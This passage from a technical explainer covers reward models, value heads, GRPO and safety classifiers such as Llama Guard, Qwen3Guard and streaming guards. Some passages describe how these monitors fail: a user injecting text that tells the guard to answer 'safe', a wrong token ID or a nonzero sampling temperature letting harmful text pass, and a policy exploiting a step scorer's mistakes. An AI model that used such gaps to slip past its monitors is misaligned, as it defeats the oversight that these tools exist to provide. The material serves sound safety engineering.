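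With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the verifier's loss is the same as the value head's, and Cobbe and colleagues call their verifier a "token-level value function". In practice, the two differ in their training data. A verifier learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, as Lambert explains, while a value head learns from the policy's current outputs. The labels for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets a 1 at every token. Lambert's other contrast, between predicting whether a token is correct and predicting the sum of later rewards, therefore doesn't fit their verifier.

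### Process reward models

A process reward model learns from a separate label for each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps in solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first wrong step. Labelers mainly saw solutions that the current model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each contained at least one mistake that the model had failed to detect. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way helped about as much as using 2.6 times as much data.

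The model, a fine-tuned GPT-4, predicts a single token after each step that stands for the label. It therefore reads the old language-model head, though Lambert gives code for the same design with a new three-output head. If p_k(y_k) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of step k, then

loss = −Σ log p_k(y_k)

where the sum runs over the labelled steps. One forward pass yields all the step predictions. The score of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, with neutral steps counted as correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67, so the product slightly favors short solutions. Taking the lowest step probability instead barely changed the results.

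Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and the process model's top choice was correct for 78.2% of them. An outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote over the final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model to label one set of solutions both by step and by outcome, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had earlier found little difference in final performance on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute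 that to the small number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues also note that in maths, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong final answer, so outcome labels provide much of the same information as step labels. They expect this to be less true in other fields.

Hand-labelling steps is expensive, so later projects have mostly looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd (2023) samples several continuations from each step and labels the step by how often they reach the correct answer. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 more generations. *R-PRM* (2025) describes such labels as costly, biased and noisy, and reports that adding a language model as a judge reduces the noise.

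A step label based on the share of continuations that succeed estimates the value at that point, so a "process" model trained on such labels approximates a value head for the model that wrote the continuations. A correct but unhelpful step can therefore get a low label, and a wrong step can get a high one if the continuations often repair it.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. The labels are again based on logical validity, but without human experts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines 20% of PRM800K with cheaper labels for whole solutions. Better labels don't make the scores safe to optimize, because a policy trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

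### A solution with an error in step three

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells three quarters of them at $2 each, and spends $20 on flour. Asked for the profit, the policy writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
2. Three quarters of 48 is 36.
3. 36 × 2 = 62 dollars.
4. 62 − 20 = 42 dollars.

Step 3 should give 72, so the answer should be 52. Assume that the policy solves this problem 70% of the time from the start, 80% after a correct step 1 and 90% after a correct step 2. After the error it recovers 5% of the time. The ideal outputs are then:

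| After | Value head | Outcome verifier | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | no target |

The value head and the verifier agree if the verifier was trained on solutions from the same policy. If the policy later learns to recheck its arithmetic and recovers 30% of the time, the value after step 3 should rise to 0.30, but the verifier will keep predicting 0.05 until someone retrains it. The process model should still score step 3 as 0, because the step is still wrong. Step 4 has no target because labelling stops at the first error. Its subtraction is correct for the number it starts from, so the process model might rate the step as right or wrong, but the product of the step scores is already close to 0.

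λ determines which steps get the blame. If each step is treated as a single action, λ = 1 gives advantages of −0.70, −0.80, −0.90 and −0.05. Training on this sample therefore makes even the two correct steps less likely, and only other, successful solutions can offset this. With λ = 0, the advantages are +0.10, +0.10, −0.85 and −0.05, which puts nearly all the blame on step 3.

That only works if the value head notices the error, and real ones often don't. Li and colleagues measured success rates by sampling many continuations from points within an answer. The rates often jumped between neighbouring steps while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of their explanation is that the squared error on one answer splits into two terms:

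(1/T) Σ (V_t − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + variance of V_t within the answer

where V̄ is the average prediction. For the four ideal values in the table, the loss is 0.19 + 0.17 = 0.36, while a constant prediction of 0.44 would get just 0.19. On this one answer, the flat prediction looks better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because averaged over enough answers the true success rates still have the lowest loss. It has to combine with limited data or training. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring tokens have very similar hidden states, so training on all of them repeats much the same update. When they applied the loss at only a few widely spaced positions, the critic's error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through an answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

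### Why GRPO drops the value head

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If the baker's solution is in a group of four with two correct answers, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each of its tokens gets −1, including those in the correct steps. If all four answers earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

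The group mean estimates the value at the start of the answer. GRPO loses only the estimates at later positions, and it doesn't need a second large network. Wei and colleagues list memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates as the usual reasons for dropping that network.

GRPO still needs the rewards r_i. For maths or code, a program that checks the result can supply them, but open-ended answers usually require a reward model or another judge. A developer can therefore drop the value head and keep the reward model. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both by training the policy directly on preference data.

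Groups are a problem when a model works as an agent, using tools over many turns, because run times vary widely and the whole group has to wait for the slowest run. Hou and colleagues went back to one answer per prompt with a separate value model, which they update twice for every policy update. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method scored 29.8%, against 27.0% for a version of GRPO with the same clipping. On the maths competition AIME 2025, the scores were 97.3% and 93.5%.

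Those results depend partly on extensive pretraining of the value model, which isn't public. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that pretraining and found that GRPO did better on reasoning tasks and worse on agent tasks. Training on single answers doesn't strictly require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Nvidia, uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and reports stable training on models of up to 30 billion weights.

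Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 answers per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 answers matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute. A critic seems most useful when answers take a lot of compute to generate. But the terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the grading tests, unlike an ordinary value head.

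There seems to be no published count of how many developers use value heads in 2026, and descriptions conflict. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) still calls PPO the standard choice. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The second description fits better with the many recent papers that treat GRPO as the method to beat. But value heads haven't disappeared from large models. Hou and colleagues' method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights.

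## How do Llama Guard and similar safety classifiers produce a score?

Llama Guard, Meta's series of safety classifiers, keeps its language-model head and adds no new output layer. Given a policy and a conversation, the model generates "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first word. But comparing the logits of the two words amounts to using a linear scoring head.

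### The policy goes into the prompt

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) divides the prompt into four parts. The first sets the task of checking either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation. The fourth specifies the output format, which is a first line with "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

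The original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the task is to check the user's message, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when the task is to check the assistant's reply.

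In a decoder, putting the policy before the conversation means that every hidden state in the conversation can depend on the rules. If the policy came last, those hidden states would be the same under every policy, and only the positions after the policy could apply the rules.

### Training on two words and a few codes

Inan and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data and used a Llama model to generate responses. Meta's red team, staff who probe models for harmful behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs. Llama Guard is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on three quarters of this data for 500 steps, about one epoch.

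The loss is ordinary next-token cross-entropy. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, specify that it covers only the tokens of the target output, so the model isn't trained to predict the policy or the conversation. If y₁ to y_n are the output tokens, then

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1})

In later versions of Llama Guard, the target has five tokens for a violation of category 2 ("unsafe", a line break, "S", "2" and an end marker) and two tokens for a harmless text.

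A model trained this way could ignore the policy and memorise what Meta considers unsafe. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed random categories that the text didn't violate from some of the training prompts. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't learn a fixed number for each kind of harm.

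### A linear head made of two vocabulary rows

Let h be the hidden state at the position where the model is about to write its verdict, and let w_unsafe and w_safe be the rows of the language-model head for the two words. As with "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment example, a softmax over just these two tokens amounts to a linear scoring head:

P(unsafe) = σ((w_unsafe − w_safe)·h)

Here, though, fine-tuning has adapted the model to the task.

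Suppose the logits are 3.1 for "unsafe" and 1.1 for "safe". The difference is 2.0, so the score from these two tokens alone is σ(2.0) = 0.88. A softmax over the full vocabulary gives a lower score because other tokens get some of the probability. If they get 10%, "unsafe" gets 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79 and "safe" gets 0.11. With a threshold of 0.8, a system would block this text if it used the two-token score but allow it if it used the full softmax.

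The training loss for the verdict token splits in the same way. If S is the combined probability of the two verdict tokens under the full softmax, then for a text labeled "unsafe"

−log P_full(unsafe) = −log σ((w_unsafe − w_safe)·h) − log S

In the example, this is 0.232 = 0.127 + 0.105. The term with σ is the usual loss for a linear classifier with two classes, and −log S penalises probability on any token other than the two verdict tokens. So training Llama Guard to write its verdict trains the two-row head as a classifier. It also pushes S towards 1, which is why the two ways of computing the score nearly agree when the guard is well trained and the prompt is correct.

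When Fedorov and colleagues compressed a Llama Guard model for phones, they kept only the 20 output tokens it needs: the two verdicts, the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and an end marker. Deleting the output layer's rows for all other tokens shrank it from 262.6 million weights to 40,960, the same size as a scoring head with 20 outputs. The software then pads the output back to its original length, so developers can use the model as before.

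### Reading the right token

Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page repeats Meta's advice to use the probability of the first token as the score. But in *Tutorial*, the forum user LuisVasquezBSC found that Llama Guard 3 outputs line breaks before its verdict, so "unsafe" has almost no probability at the first output position, however harmful the text is. Adding the line breaks to the end of the prompt fixes this by making the verdict come next. For a harmless question about how to kill a process in Linux, the corrected code gives a P(unsafe) of 0.00004.

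Another pitfall appears in ctdfuji's thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, where one user's output shows that "unsafe" is token 39257, but another user's code reads the score from token 39527. That code runs without an error but would probably return a number near zero for every text, so a guard that relied on it would never block anything.

In an example from the same thread, an answer advises someone who feels low to go to a bar and get drunk. The classifier gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.975 and the digit of the category a probability of 0.728. The second probability is conditional on the classifier having already written "unsafe", so it reflects uncertainty about which rule the answer breaks.

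To get a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues put one category at a time in the prompt and read the verdict token. The current version of Llama Guard has 14 categories, so this takes 14 passes over the same conversation, while a new head with 14 outputs would need only one pass.

Some deployments don't use a score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes a wrapper that looks for the word "unsafe" in the generated text and leaves the score field empty. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page offers the model as a text generator with a default temperature of 0.6. The software divides the logits by the temperature and samples a token from the resulting probabilities. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", "unsafe" has a probability of σ(2/0.6) = 0.97, so about one request in 30 would return "safe" for the same text. A temperature of zero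 removes the randomness, but it also fixes the threshold at 0.5 when the two verdict tokens are the only likely ones.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Later versions kept the method and changed the base model. Llama Guard 2 has eight billion weights and belongs to the Llama 3 family, according to OpenRouter's *Meta* listing. Llama Guard 3 8B is based on Llama 3.1, covers eight languages and takes its categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta also released a text-only version with one billion weights and a version with 11 billion that accepts an image along with the text. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page lists 13 categories for the one-billion-weight model, from violent crimes to elections, and the full list adds a fourteenth for abuse of code interpreters.

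Llama Guard 4 appeared on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) page. It has 12 billion weights and accepts text and several images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared feed-forward network that processes every token and 16 others that a router chooses from. According to a model card on NVIDIA's site, Meta removed the router and the 16 optional networks, kept the shared one, and fine-tuned the resulting model without further pretraining.

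On Meta's internal test of English text, Llama Guard 4 found 69% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. Its detection rate was 4 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's, and its false alarm rate was 3 points lower. In seven other languages, it found 43% of the unsafe answers. Meta left out comparisons with other companies' classifiers because those follow different policies.

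Llama Guard 4 seems to be the latest version of Llama Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still called it the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026, and researchers who published new guards in July 2026 used it as a baseline.

### Other guards that judge a whole text

Most of the well-known alternatives also keep the language-model head, but they differ in how much of the policy a user can change. The alternatives include ShieldGemma (Google), WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI), Granite Guardian (IBM), Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba) and Shieldstral (Mistral).

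| Guard | Readout | Policy input | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Verdict token, then written codes | Editable list of categories | Safe or unsafe, 14 categories |
| ShieldGemma | Logits of "Yes" and "No" | One guideline in the prompt | Violation or not |
| WildGuard | Written yes/no answers | Fixed instruction | Harmful prompt, harmful answer, refusal |
| Granite Guardian | "Yes" or "No" token | Definition of one risk in the prompt | Risk present or not |
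| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Written verdict | Fixed policy, two levels of strictness | Safe, controversial or unsafe, 9 categories, refusal |
| Shieldstral | Logits of "yes" and "no" | Any yes/no question | Yes or no |

*Shieldstral* (2026) is the clearest example of the two-row head. Mistral trains the three-billion-parameter model with cross-entropy over the full vocabulary but computes only the "yes" and "no" rows at inference. An operator writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and gets a number between 0 and 1.

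Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard-Gen has a third label, "controversial", for texts that are safe under some reasonable policies and unsafe under others. Alibaba's Qwen team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in training makes a guard more permissive (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team therefore trained a strict and a permissive model on one half of the data, used both to label the other half, and marked the texts that received different labels as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

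The report compares guards by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a guard finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On seven English benchmarks for prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen averages 90.0, WildGuard 85.8, Llama Guard 3 8B 79.4, Llama Guard 4 75.9 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 70.4. But the 90.0 uses whichever of Qwen3Guard-Gen's two modes did better on each benchmark, which an operator couldn't know in advance. In a single mode, its scores in the report average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), about the same as WildGuard and slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

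The choice of mode matters a lot on individual benchmarks. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the same model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Much of the difference between two guards on such a benchmark may therefore come from how closely each guard's policy matches the labellers' policy. This may also be why Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 here but better on Meta's own test.

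### Do guards follow an edited policy?

A policy in the prompt is useful only if the verdict changes when the policy does. The original evidence that Llama Guard's verdicts do so is weak. Inan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The area was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's classifier. The two policies forbid many of the same things, so a classifier that ignored the policy text could still do well on this test.

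A stricter test removes a rule and checks whether the guard stops enforcing it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules from it, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed to read a list of rules from the prompt, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first.

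DynaGuard's low figure is good evidence that it often enforces rules that have been removed. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is less reliable. Without reasoning, that model had an F1 of only 26.9% under the full policy, so it seems to have missed most violations even before the rule was removed. A model that labels nearly everything safe will seem to adapt correctly when a rule is removed, unless the count excludes violations it had already missed. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the policy's meaning hadn't changed.

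In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with images. They matched 265 images with policies from different settings, so that almost every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For instance, a medical site may allow nudity that a family site blocks. A model earns points on the main score only by changing its verdict correctly when the policy changes. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, ShieldGemma 2 (Google's image guard) scored 4.5, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 45.5.

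The task partly explains Llama Guard 4's result, since Meta doesn't intend the model to classify images without accompanying text. Its overall accuracy in the test was 51.4%, hardly better than guessing. So the test shows that Llama Guard 4 can't do this task, but not how it would respond to an edited policy on ordinary conversations.

Training can improve matters. Song and colleagues' own model, with seven billion weights, scored 72.1. They trained it on pairs of prompts that contain the same image but different policies, one that blocks the image and one that permits it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m a chosen margin, one part of the loss is

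loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_permit))

The loss is zero once the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the permitting one. This is similar to training a reward model on preference pairs, but with two policies for one image instead of two answers to one prompt. The model did almost as well on policies it hadn't seen in training (70.4) as on those it had (73.8), although the same researchers wrote both sets.

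Other developers use much the same remedy. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a guard may not apply a new policy placed in its prompt, and its training data repeats the same content under different rules, with a fresh label for each. Shieldstral's training data pairs a violent text with a question about violence (answer "yes") and a question about a neighbouring category (answer "no"). Inan and colleagues used an early version of this method on a much smaller dataset, deleting the violated category and changing the label to "safe".

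On Mistral's own test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral reaches an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times larger, reaches 94.1%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The policies were only partly new to Shieldstral, because 10 of the 12 broad categories have rough counterparts in its training data. Mistral also generated the test texts with a language model, in much the same way as some of the training texts.

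### An editable policy or a fixed head

When the policy is in the prompt, an operator can try out a new rule in minutes. One guard can serve both a bank that forbids investment advice and a general chatbot that may give it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify its own categories and threshold. *AdaGuard* (2026) returns a separate verdict for each policy in a list and can write out its reasoning for the difficult ones. Written category codes also show a human reviewer which rule the guard flagged.

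The disadvantages are mostly practical. The model has to process the policy along with each conversation, and Meta's full category descriptions run to several hundred words. The score depends on the template, the line breaks and the token IDs. The prompt also contains both the instructions and the conversation, so a user can include text that tells the guard to answer "safe". Inan and colleagues list such prompt injection among Llama Guard's weaknesses.

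A fixed head needs no policy text and returns every category score in one pass. Inan and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service as giving developers similar output, a probability for each of 11 categories. But if the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the head. Starting from an existing guard model reduces that work. Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20% of the ToxicChat training data did about as well as plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it.

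The two designs can be combined. An editable policy requires rules in the prompt and training with varied rules, but it doesn't require the language-model head, so a new scoring head with one output could learn from the same prompts and labels. The developer would lose the written categories and would have to train the new head before using the classifier. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) keeps the written verdict. It fine-tunes the whole model to write safety judgements, then freezes it and trains separate heads on top, including one for ordered levels of severity.

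A fixed head is probably the better choice for an operator whose policy rarely changes, because a prompt that is seldom edited still adds cost and ways to fail. An operator with many customers or frequent rule changes has good reason to keep the policy in the prompt, but should test each edit on texts whose correct label changes as a result. Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard in both forms. The Gen models write a verdict on a complete text, and the Stream models have an added classification head that scores each token as the answer is generated.

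## How can a safety classifier score an answer while it is being written?

A streaming guard reads a score from a decoder's hidden state after every token of an answer, so an operator can stop the answer partway through. This takes little compute because of the decoder's architecture, but training is harder because the developer has to choose a label for an unfinished answer.

### One pass for every prefix

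Because a decoder never uses later tokens, it computes the same hidden states for a finished answer of 500 tokens as it would have computed while the answer was still growing. A scoring head applied at every position,

p_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

therefore gives a probability of harm for all 500 prefixes in a single forward pass. In training, one answer provides up to 500 labelled examples for little more than the cost of one. In use, the guard reads the prompt once and then processes each new token as the chatbot produces it. An encoder would have to start again each time, because a new token can change its hidden states at every earlier position.

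A guard that writes its verdict must write a new one for every prefix it checks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this with Qwen3Guard-Gen by giving it the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, Gen runs 16 checks and processes 4,352 answer tokens in total, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each of the 512 tokens once. Reusing stored keys and values would remove much of the repetition, but Gen would still have to process its closing instructions and write a verdict at each check.

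Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms, since a single high score can stop the answer. If each of 500 scores had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly high, the guard would stop 39% of harmless answers. The real figure would be much lower because scores at neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. Developers still protect against isolated high scores. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

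### Labels for an unfinished answer

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Developers differ in how they label such a beginning when the full answer turns out to be harmful, as four guards show.

| Guard | Label before the harmful part | Label from the harmful part on |
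|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (Alibaba) | Safe | Unsafe or controversial |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (Astroware AI) | Safe | Unsafe |
| StreamGuard (SB Intuitions) | Estimated risk of a harmful ending | Estimated risk of a harmful ending |

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Every prefix of an answer gets the label of the complete answer, so nobody has to mark where the harm occurs. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that such labels mark even an opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever it begins a harmful answer.

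That objection is weaker than it looks, because "The" also begins many harmless answers. As with PPO value heads, the best score for a prefix is the average outcome, which here is the share of training answers starting with that prefix that end up harmful. The labels are noisy, but a guard with enough data can average out the noise. A more serious problem is that the best score depends on the mix of training answers. If dangerous prompts nearly always come with harmful answers in the data, the guard can predict the label from the prompt alone.

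For Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba looks for the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe. Several language models write continuations for each prefix of a harmful answer, and Qwen3Guard-Gen labels the results. If it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefix alone. This second check is needed because a language model may continue a harmless sentence in a harmful way. The boundary is the last token of the first prefix that fails both checks. Earlier tokens are labeled safe, and the rest get the label of the whole answer.

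Qwen3Guard-Stream has separate heads for prompts and answers. The prompt head classifies the prompt once, at its end, while the answer head classifies the answer at each token. Both predict a level of risk and a category of harm, but the category counts towards the loss only if the text is unsafe or controversial. On seven English benchmarks for answers, the largest Stream model averages an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the Gen model of the same size, which is given the complete answer. Both averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scores better on each benchmark.

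Alibaba also tested Qwen3Guard-Stream's timing on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. In 86% of them, the first flag fell within the marked sentence. But Kavumba and colleagues point out that the marked sentence is the answer's first sentence in 91% of cases, so a guard that flagged every answer in its first sentence would do better on this test. Alibaba's 569 examples that include a model's reasoning are harder. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of them.

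StreamGuard, the guard that Kavumba and colleagues built, has no boundary between safe and unsafe tokens. Its target at a prefix is the average harm score of M sampled continuations:

v_t = (1/M) Σ harm(prompt, prefix + continuation m)

Four language models each generate four continuations, so M is 16, and Qwen3Guard scores the completed answers. If 12 of the 16 get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, the target is 0.75, even if the original answer ended harmlessly. The last token gets the label of the original answer. The averaged target is close to what a guard trained on whole-answer labels would learn in the ideal case, but it is less noisy than those labels because it averages over 16 endings.

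On the same 813 answers, the eight-billion-weight StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and never flagged 4.9%. The corresponding Qwen3Guard-Stream model, in strict mode, flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's gain doesn't seem to come from simply flagging more answers, which could improve a guard's result on this test because every answer in it is harmful. On another benchmark, XSTest, the two guards wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless answers (4.5% and 4.6%). The middle-sized StreamGuard also missed fewer harmful answers than its Qwen3Guard-Stream counterpart, but it flagged more harmless ones (6.0% against 4.9%).

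The forecast depends on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful answers in time with Llama 3 8B alone, but 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone, presumably because Qwen's continuations were less often harmful. Using the worst score among the 16 continuations instead of the average raised the share flagged in time to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%. Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, though Kavumba and colleagues found that they could label only every fourth or eighth token after the opening with little loss.

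### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt shortcut

Lenin and colleagues describe in unusual detail how the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 failed and how they changed it. They developed the guard and ran all the tests themselves.

The main model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B with a linear head that has two outputs, "safe" and "unsafe". Its input is a short policy, the user's prompt and the answer, but it scores only the answer's tokens.

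The new head starts with all its weights at zero. In this model, the 1,024 entries of the last hidden state have a typical size of 4.2. Random head weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, would therefore give starting logits with a standard deviation of about 0.02 × 4.2 × √1,024 = 2.7. Lenin and colleagues tried this and saw very large gradients, after which the model gave the same prediction for everything. A head of zeros gives every token a probability of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The first training step changes only the head, because a zero head passes no gradient back to the layers below.

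Each harmful training answer carries an onset, the point at which its harmful part begins. Tokens before the onset have the label 0 and the others have 1. The loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropy (CE) at each token:

loss = Σ k_t CE(y_t, p_t) / Σ k_t

The weight k_t is 5 within 16 tokens of the onset of harm in answers that turn from safe to harmful, and 1 everywhere else. The higher weight makes the guard learn more from the few tokens that determine when it should stop an answer.

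HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. For example, the scores 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81 would stop the answer at the fourth token. The high threshold is for very short harmful answers, which a rule based on long runs of high scores would miss. The lower one is for answers that gradually become harmful. Later low scores can't reverse a decision to stop.

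The first version of the guard learned from 478,532 answers, 144,721 of them harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers contained any safe text before the harm, because the models that wrote them usually complied at once. The guard therefore had few examples from which to learn where an answer turns harmful, and it could often do well by scoring the prompt instead.

To measure this, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt with two answers, one that stays safe and one that becomes harmful partway through. The first version flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Among the harmful answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

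The guard must have used the answers a little, because it never flagged only the safe answer. If it had relied on the prompt plus random noise, it should have flagged only the safe answer about as often as only the harmful one. Lenin and colleagues also treat this result as a sign that the guard ignored the answers, but the early flags and the large share of pairs with identical verdicts are better evidence that the prompt dominated. An intermediate version showed the same pattern on public benchmarks, where 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer.

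Lenin and colleagues then produced 106,043 corrective answers based on the first version's mistakes. Every safe answer has a harmful counterpart to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the harmful answers begin with safe text. A language model wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the exact point where the harmful text begins is known. An independent judge checked the labels of every pair.

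Two failed attempts show why the details of the training data matter. Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without harmful counterparts, halved the false alarm rate but reduced recall by 17 points. In the other attempt, different language models wrote the safe and the harmful answers. The share of correctly handled pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The classifier probably achieved part of the apparent progress by telling the models' writing styles apart.

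Training on the final corrective data didn't produce a better guard by itself. In an earlier round, the corrected model had an F1 of 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the first version. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the two models:

θ_released = ½ θ_first + ½ θ_corrected

The average keeps most of the correction and separates safe from harmful answers better at a single threshold. The table gives results on six English benchmarks with 12,347 answers. Macro F1 is the mean of the six F1 scores.

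| Measure | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| Harmful answers missed on WildGuardTest | 28.7% | 30.1% |

The released HaloGuard 2.0 has a higher average score than the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model in strict mode (81.0) and about the same average as the best Qwen3Guard-Gen models (83.57), which have at least five times as many weights. But it leads clearly on only two of the six benchmarks and trails the best guard by 3.6 to 9.3 points on the other four.

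The comparison also favours HaloGuard 2.0 in two ways. Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same benchmarks, although choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the score only to 83.3. They also used errors on these benchmarks as starting points for the corrective data. They removed copies and near-duplicates, but new texts modelled on benchmark errors could still improve the benchmark score more than performance elsewhere. Testing on separate halves can't rule this out, because errors from both halves had already shaped the training data.

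Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at detecting harm that begins mid-answer. In an earlier round, recall on such cases was 47.6% for the equal average and 72.6% for the corrected model alone, although the equal average had the higher macro F1 (81.0 versus 76.3). Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair result for the released guard, so it is unclear how much of the prompt shortcut remains.

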